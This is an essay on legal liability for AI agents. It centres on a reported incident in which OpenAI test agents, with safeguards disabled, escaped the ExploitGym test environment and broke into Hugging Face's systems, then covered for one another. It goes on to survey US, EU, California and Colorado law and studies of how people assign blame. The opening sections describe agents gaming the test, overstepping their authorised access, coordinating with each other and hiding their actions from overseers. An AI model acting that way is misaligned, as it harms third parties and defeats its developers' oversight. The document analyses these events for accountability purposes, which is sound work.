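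In July 2026 OpenAI was scoring several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

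### Whether the models did what they were told

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the agents had cheated and then spent days trying to hide it. Their attempt to hide it is hard to explain unless they knew they were breaking the test's limits, so it is doubtful that they were faithfully pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them.

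In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. Some had also read a public description of the test and told the others that the grader would check whether they had used the intended method. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they expected this check, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

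Unlike the CoastRunners boat, these agents were trying to earn points that did not exist, so their training rewards are a more likely cause of the break-in. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, but it is the most direct link between the break-in and an objective that people wrote.

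The agents also had little reason to stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. If a model gets no reward for admitting it is stuck, it will fairly predictably try something worse. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

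The objective made a break-in more likely, roughly as an unrealistic sales target makes fraud more likely at a bank, but it did not make one inevitable. "Faithful pursuit" is therefore too generous a description of the break-in. Some agents read about the attack on Hugging Face and refused to join it, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another noted that the access was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

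### What OpenAI and Hugging Face said

In its first account, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. In August it wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its technical report called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

These statements about the break-in are probably true, but OpenAI had had warnings for weeks beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to find similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and began fixing the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents got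 into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. Its blog post of 26 August says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says they "could have". Only "should have" admits a failure, so anyone suing OpenAI will probably quote the blog post.

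Hugging Face's public response was friendly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, which suggests that the clean-up took a lot of work. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and concluded that AI safety depends on openness and on "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI published his statement in its own announcement while the two companies were still investigating together, so he was unlikely to complain there. His conclusion also suits Hugging Face's business, which relies on people sharing models openly.

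### Tools, rogues and corporate choices

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At an event on 25 September he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", people would not wonder what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson also criticised language that humanises AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

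Ferguson's comparison fits the test better than the break-in. OpenAI told its models to attack the software in the test, but they attacked Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent posted "GO", though no person had told it to. But Ferguson does not need the comparison to reach his conclusion. A company that sets thousands of agents to work can be responsible for where they end up, much as a blasting company can be responsible for windows it never meant to break.

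In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he did not think a developer should be held responsible for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The two positions are consistent because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI built the models, chose the task and ran the test itself.

Critics of the companies also dislike the word "rogue". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authority. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing at which Painter testified, complained that AI executives say their product is out of control and then say "we're not responsible for it". Resistbot's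 petition to Congress, *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, blames OpenAI and Anthropic for deliberately switching off safety guardrails during tests, and calls this negligence rather than an accident.

The petition is half right. OpenAI could not have measured how well its models hack if they had refused to hack, so it had good reason to switch off the refusals. It had much less reason to run the tests without monitoring, and that is the hardest of its choices to defend. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have made them worse at hacking, so the test would have been just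 as informative.

### The intent problem

At the same hearing, on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the legal difficulty. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Derek Johnson, 2026).

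The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. If an employee had written "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, prosecutors would have had much of that proof. A court could then have convicted OpenAI too, because American companies are generally liable for crimes their employees commit at work and partly for the company's benefit.

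An AI agent is not a legal person, so it commits no crime that a court could attribute to OpenAI. The company's staff intended to run the agents, but according to the company, none of them intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not connect the agents to the intrusion until 20 July. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not be looking at a charge under the act as it stands.

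Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity and AI, thinks only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several such incidents a company at least knows what its agents can do. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

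This is a good moral argument, but it does not prove intent. A company can know that its agents sometimes break into other people's computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one at the time. Taking a known risk without a good reason is recklessness, and recklessness appears in the act only in connection with damage that follows an intentional break-in. The dates also matter, since a company can learn only from incidents it has already discovered.

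Prosecutors might try to prove wilful blindness instead. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that people can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Prosecutors would have a strong case if OpenAI's staff had left the monitors off to avoid finding out what the agents were doing. Nothing in OpenAI's published accounts suggests this, and more likely, nobody had extended the monitors to these tests. The programmer's-knowledge rule from the Singapore cryptocurrency case would raise a similar question, because it counts what a company learns while its program is still running.

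Victims can sue under the act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same problem as prosecutors. Congress also ruled out claims under the act for negligent software design. Ohm suggested giving people a new right to sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack.

### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Negligence requires no intent, and the case that OpenAI was negligent is strong. It had seen agents get onto the internet in May, and it resumed the July tests without the monitors. After the break-in, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Painter testified that about 700 of some 10,000 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied to them, about seven would have taken part.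 Seven might still have been enough to break in, which is another reason the monitors should have been running.

OpenAI could answer that it had tested the barriers around its models, and that the models got out through flaws nobody knew about. Reasonable care does not require anticipating every flaw. But OpenAI had already watched its agents find other ways out, so it could have foreseen this kind of harm without knowing which flaw they would use next.

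Even if OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face might still struggle to recover any money. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Judging by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face lost mainly its staff's time and the secrecy of some code, data and passwords, so the same rule could block its claim.

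Recklessness is harder to prove, because somebody must have understood the risk and chosen to run it. By OpenAI's account, the company's knowledge was split among a team in May, the staff on call in June, and leaders in July who missed its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That helps to show that a company had the facts, but not that anyone decided to ignore a danger. The June advice is better evidence of that, because the responders had linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and still thought the run could continue. A court would want to know why they thought so.

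Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Mackenzie Arnold had earlier recommended strict liability to the Senate for attacks on critical infrastructure, and compared it with the law on releasing hazardous chemicals. Neither proposal would clearly cover the break-in, because it injured nobody and a website for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

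A court could try to hold OpenAI liable without a new law or proof of negligence by treating the tests as an abnormally dangerous activity. Blasting is in this category, so companies must pay for the damage it causes even when they take every precaution. But courts mostly reserve the category for activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. OpenAI's best defense is therefore its own figures, which suggest that reasonable care would have worked, but those figures are also the best evidence that it was negligent.

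Blame would depend heavily on what OpenAI's leaders knew. The middle column of the table follows the company's account, and the other two use hypothetical facts.

| Could OpenAI be at fault or liable? | No warnings before July | OpenAI's account | Leaders saw agents getting out and let them continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional access | No | No | Possibly, through wilful blindness |
| Recklessness | No | Doubtful | Yes |
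| Negligence | Arguable | Likely | Yes |
| Strict liability, if a law imposed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It blames their decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious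 but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The wording about causing access helps LASST because OpenAI started the agents, but "knowingly" raises the intent problem again. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites a new California law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". That law removes a possible defense, but LASST must still prove what OpenAI knew.

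LASST must also explain why it is suing when Hugging Face is not a party. It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says the incident diverted its work and resources. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. LASST therefore has a reasonable argument, though OpenAI will probably contest it.

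LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face. One part of the proposed order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorisation. OpenAI denies ever having done this, and it could comply with that part even if its agents broke in somewhere else. Another part, covering unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm, would be more useful because it could apply to how OpenAI runs its tests. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says the aim is to change how companies develop AI. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported.

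### The FTC investigation

News reports at the end of September confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It reportedly concerns the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

The FTC does not have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in, but to show that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice substantially injured consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The injury may be hard to prove, because the direct victim was a company and, by OpenAI's account, the agents obtained limited private data. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can order the company to change, often through a settlement, and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

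Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed records of who authorised a task and what limits they set. Such records would be valuable here because responsibility depends heavily on who saw the warnings and who decided to continue. The investigation had produced no publicly reported charges or settlement by early December.

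### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley summarized the law he wanted as "If you break it, you pay for it." On 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that both the developers of AI agents and their operators (whoever puts an agent to work) could face civil and criminal liability for hacking.

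Accounts of the bill differ on how much fault it requires. Before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a lower threshold for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable only if they knew about the danger of reckless damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

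OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It clearly knew that its models might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they did it. By 葉's description, a case against it as developer would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Such a case would resemble an ordinary negligence claim, except that Murphy says executives could go to prison.

The most serious objection to the bill is that it could send people to prison for carelessness. American law does sometimes punish criminal negligence, but usually because somebody has died, as in the Uber crash that led a grand jury to charge Rafaela Vasquez. Prison seems too harsh for an engineer who forgot to extend a monitor to one more test, and a senior executive may never have heard of the test. Civil liability on the same terms would be much easier to defend, since it would make the company pay without treating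 a careless employee as a criminal.

Bailey is not sure that rewriting this hacking law to cover agents would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Another difficulty is that users can strip the safeguards from models that developers release for anyone to download. The bill would need to settle whether safeguards that can be removed this way count as reasonable.

At the hearing, most of the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about China. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Ernst's point is a better argument against a pause than against this bill, which would let companies keep developing agents as long as they took reasonable precautions.

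Ferguson thinks new laws are premature until existing ones have proved inadequate. Ohm agrees that the FTC and state negligence law can do something, but told Liu that without clearer legislation the courts will produce "a lot of confusing case law". The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments there that President Trump called "morally binding".

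The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but the next day LaCasse described it as a plan. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

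## New liability laws in the European Union, California and Colorado

The European Union, California and Colorado have already adopted new liability laws that cover AI, while the Hawley-Murphy bill may never pass. Unlike the bill, none of these laws provides for imprisoning executives. They differ in who can bring a claim, what a claimant must prove and which losses can be compensated.

In an invented case, a developer sells an AI agent that manages computer storage to a storage company, which tells it to cut storage costs. The agent deletes every backup that nobody has opened for two years, and the company's costs fall by a third. Two customers had already lost their originals, so a retired teacher loses her family photographs and a self-employed architect loses ten years of drawings.

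### The European directive: who can claim, and from whom

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they had been careful. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone modifies them substantially. An AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification.

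The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. In the United States, OpenAI and the social media companies still dispute whether they sell products. The directive leaves some room for that argument in Europe, because its preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, and a chatbot's maker might say that bad advice is only information. The teacher does not face this argument, because the agent harmed her by deleting files.

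The teacher can claim from the developer, and also from the storage company if it built the agent for its own use, sold it under its own name, or made it part of a storage product it sells. When both are liable, either can be required to pay her in full and then try to recover a share from the other. If the storage company only bought and ran the agent, the directive does not cover it, and she would have to rely on her contract or on national negligence law. The developer cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the storage company gave the instruction. This helps when several people have shaped an objective, because she does not have to work out their shares before being paid.

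The architect gets nothing under the directive, which covers destroyed data only if it is not used for professional purposes. A folder of both drawings and holiday pictures might not qualify either, because the preamble excludes data used even partly for work. A laptop used for both work and leisure would qualify, however, because the directive excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. The stated reason for the stricter rule on data is to avoid too many lawsuits. Companies cannot claim for their own losses at all.

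Even the teacher may not receive much. The directive covers material losses, such as a specialist's fee for trying to recover the photographs, but whether she can claim for distress depends on national law. If she could download the pictures again for free, she would normally have no material loss. She would not have to bear the €500 that claimants previously had to pay themselves for property damage. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes this change for Austrian businesses.

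### When an obedient agent is defective

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts judge the product's safety rather than how well it does its job, so an agent that cut costs by a third can still be defective. The test resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but European courts must also consider factors such as the product's design, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning.

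The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias argued almost the opposite, that a learning machine's unpredictability excuses the people who made it. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a directive. The binding article lists the ability to learn among the circumstances that courts must consider, so a claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people could expect.

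The teacher has a good case. People can reasonably expect a storage agent not to destroy the last copy of someone's photographs, and an instruction to cut costs is one of the most likely it will receive. A warning in the manual that the agent may delete files would not protect the developer from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the teacher could not win merely by showing that the developer later released a version that asks before deleting, because a better product does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

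Her case would be much weaker if the storage company had told the agent to delete every backup unopened for two years. The agent would have done what any buyer would expect, and the flaw would lie in the company's instruction. The more exactly a deployer spells out a harmful objective, the harder it is to call the product defective.

### Evidence and presumptions

The teacher must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she has never seen the agent's instructions or records. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the agent's record of its decisions, the rewards used in training, and any tests of how it handled backups. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the developer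 to present technical material in an understandable form.

If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume this if the claimant shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage, or that an "obvious malfunction" in normal use caused the loss. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The malfunction ground does little to help a claimant harmed by a misspecified objective, because the agent worked as designed.

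Another presumption, more useful to her, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage. She then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The directive gives no percentages, but suppose a court normally wanted to be 90 per cent sure, and the evidence made it 70 per cent sure that the agent was defective. She would usually lose, but with the presumption she would win unless the developer rebutted it, perhaps by showing that the agent reliably kept last copies in testing.

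She can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the agent works. But a judge can easily understand an instruction to cut storage costs, so the court might decide that she does not need the presumption. The presumption would help her more if the problem came from a reward hidden in the agent's training.

The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to clarify these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that business leaders and lawyers at a meeting in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws would divide the single market and lead to more lawsuits. Their worry about inconsistency has some basis. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive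 difficulties", and that this wording may not be compatible with the directive.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

A developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so failing to read the research is not a defense.

AI researchers have known since at least the CoastRunners boat that objectives can go wrong. The developer could reply that the defence concerns this agent's specific defect, and that nobody had discovered that the agent would delete last copies.

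Germany's highest civil court dealt with a similar reply in 2009, in a case about car airbags that had gone off without a crash. Applying the German law based on the 1985 directive, it held that the defence depended on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault in the car. If the EU's Court of Justice took the same view of AI agents, the defence would almost always fail for misspecified objectives, because the general risk is well known.

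That may go too far, because legislators chose to keep the defence, which would then hardly ever protect an AI developer. It would be fairer to ask whether any available test could have exposed the defect. The storage agent's developer would still lose, since it could have filled a test system with old backups, told the agent to cut costs, and checked what was left. The defence would be stronger if the agent had passed every test known at the time and deleted backups only during an unusual exchange with another company's agent.

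The developer may also have to keep up with new research. The defence depends on what was known when the product was placed on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If researchers published a test in March that exposed the defect, a developer still updating its agent in June would probably struggle to argue that nobody could have found it.

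The directive lets countries restrict or exclude the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer whose product has an undiscoverable defect could therefore owe compensation to a teacher in Helsinki but not to one in Berlin.

### Which countries have adopted it

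EU members have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, and it knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. A committee backed Sweden's bill in November, but the bill would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Januschewsky wrote that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

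A delay in passing national law matters to claimants because a directive generally binds governments, not private companies. Until Austria passes its law, a teacher in Vienna could not simply rely on the new rules in a claim against the developer. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

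### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The architect would have to sue under national law and, unless the contract helped, would usually have to prove that someone was at fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused what its AI system did.

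Suppose the storage company carelessly allowed the agent to delete backups without anyone's approval. The company could argue that a busy employee would have approved the deletions anyway, so its carelessness made no difference. Under the proposal, the architect would have had to prove the carelessness and show that it had probably influenced the agent's behaviour and that this behaviour caused the loss. The court could then have presumed the link between the carelessness and the deletion, leaving the company to disprove it. For an ordinary system like this one, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

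BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, objected that consumers would still have had to prove fault, which is hard when they cannot see inside the system. The criticism was fair, but the proposal would have been better than nothing for the architect, whom the product directive does not help.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.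 But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and punishes those that break its rules, and it gives the architect no right to compensation.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison suits a malfunction better than an agent that follows a bad instruction. Her proposal for a liability law that covers testing and development matters more. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the product directive applies only to products that companies have placed on the market or put into service.

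### California's AB 316

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". So neither the developer nor the storage company could defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the backups.

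The law preserves all other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained only the ban. In September 2025, the Senate clarified which defences would remain, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*.

Both customers could sue in California, since the law does not exclude professional data or limit who can claim. But it gives them no new right to compensation, so they would still have to prove negligence. The storage company could reply that it could not have foreseen the deletion, that the developer was more at fault, or that a careful architect would have kept another copy. A court might also reject the claim because the loss was purely financial, as it might with a claim by Hugging Face. The customers' contracts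 with the storage company might also limit what it owes them.

A defendant barred from saying "the AI did it" can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. That argument requires different evidence, because the storage company has to discuss what a sensible company would have known and tested, which turns attention back to its own decisions. The ban is a modest change, since courts would probably have been sceptical of the defence anyway. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

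Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The bill preserved the other defences, so a careful company lost little protection that it would need.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the old law's duty of care and impact assessments, Ogletree Deakins reports. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation.

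Neither the teacher nor the architect could use Colorado's rule on dividing fault. The rule applies only to claims under the state's discrimination laws, and only when software has materially influenced a "consequential decision" about a person. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists the areas covered as employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. Deleting a backup is not a decision of this kind. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law also excludes technology used for cybersecurity and system reliability.

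The rule would apply if the storage company told the same agent to cut staff costs and the agent rejected older job applicants because they tended to expect higher pay. If an applicant won $100,000 and the court found the storage company 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent, the storage company would owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. As Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains, the law creates no joint liability beyond what existing law allows, and Colorado generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If the storage company went bankrupt, the applicant would probably recover only $30,000. Under the European rule for shared liability, a claimant could collect the whole sum from the developer, though the product directive does not cover discrimination.

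The developer would not be liable if it had sold the agent only for managing storage. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, developers are liable only for uses that they intended, documented, marketed or agreed to in a contract, while deployers are liable for their own acts even when they use a tool in ways its developer did not intend. This rule is reasonable when an employer misuses a storage tool, but it gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses of a general-purpose agent narrowly. Mondaq reports that the law also voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination.

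### Paying without being blamed

Under the European directive, a court can decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. To order the developer to compensate the teacher, it only has to find that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her loss. It does not have to find out who at the storage company wrote the instruction, whether anyone suggested an exception for last copies, or who let the agent delete files without approval. The developer's insurer might pay, and nobody would have to give the teacher an explanation. Disclosure could reveal some of these facts, but the developer could settle before the trial.

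The directive's preamble calls liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" how to share the risks of modern production fairly. That is too strong, since public compensation funds can also share risks. Still, liability without fault has the advantage that the teacher can be compensated even if each person involved made a defensible choice. The directive also leaves national negligence law in place, so a claimant can still try to establish fault.

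Liability without fault can seem harsh to small developers. Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool and plans to test an app with other users, argues that product liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software. A careful one-person business would owe as much as a large company for the same damage, and national law cannot cap the amount. The directive lets manufacturers that use a small firm's software as a component agree with the firm not to recover the money from it, but the teacher could still claim from the firm directly.

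The American laws give courts more room to assign blame. California's law forbids one excuse and, in a negligence case, leaves the court to decide whether a company was careless. Colorado's law requires courts to compare the fault of developers and deployers. In the rejected applicant's case, a judgment would assign each company a percentage of the fault, but it would not identify the manager who told the agent to cut staff costs.

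## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI chooses harmful means

Colorado's law requires fault to be divided between several parties, and in American negligence trials jurors usually decide the split. Most will rely on their own sense of who is to blame. Psychologists study that sense by giving people a short story about a harm and asking them to score how much everyone involved is to blame.

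*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story about a badly specified goal. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The system weighs various options, decides that hacking is the best way to fulfil the request, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

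### Who chose the crime

Fifty people read this version and scored Henry and the AI from 0 to 100. On average they gave the AI 78 for blame and Henry 45. They also thought that the AI had done more to cause the loss (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee it (68 against 38). When asked to explain their scores, they most often mentioned intent and foresight (26 per cent of explanations), followed by autonomy (20 per cent) and rule-breaking (18 per cent).

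In a second study, about 160 new participants each read one of three versions. In one, Henry sets both the goal and the means by telling the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. Another repeats the vague request. In the third, Henry gives no instruction. He only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI decides on its own to seek influence through money and to get that money by hacking.

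With the vague request, the AI scored 74 for blame and Henry 50. When Henry ordered the hacking, his score rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. The third version's scores were close to those for the vague request, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Henry. Participants evidently cared whether the AI had chosen the crime, but hardly cared whether it had also chosen the goal.

Henry's 49 in the third version is surprisingly high for a man who only talked about his plans, which suggests that a middling score on these scales is weak evidence of real condemnation. The difference between 50 and 87 is more informative because it shows how much less people blame someone for setting a vague goal than for asking for a crime.

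### Swapping the roles

Henry and the AI do different things in these stories, so the scores do not show whether people judge machines and humans by the same standard. Carro and Lagnado therefore reversed the roles for another 160 people. In one version, the AI tells Henry to hack the bank and he does it. In the other, the AI tells him to "generate money quickly" and he decides on his own to hack the bank.

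| Story | Blame for the one giving the instruction | Blame for the one doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking, the AI obeys | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders the hacking, Henry obeys | 57 | 87 |
| Henry asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money, Henry chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI for the same conduct in all four comparisons. The gap was widest for following an order, where the AI received a blame rating of 47 and Henry received 87. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy, since people assume a human can refuse an order but see an AI that receives one as closer to a tool.

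That explanation is plausible, but the reversed stories were also stranger, because the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign and was labelled "rogue" in one version. Some readers may have found this AI hard to take seriously and scored the only believable character instead.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The next study added the company that developed the AI as a possible target of blame. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not done adequate security tests, which experts said could have predicted the failure. Henry had also left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36.

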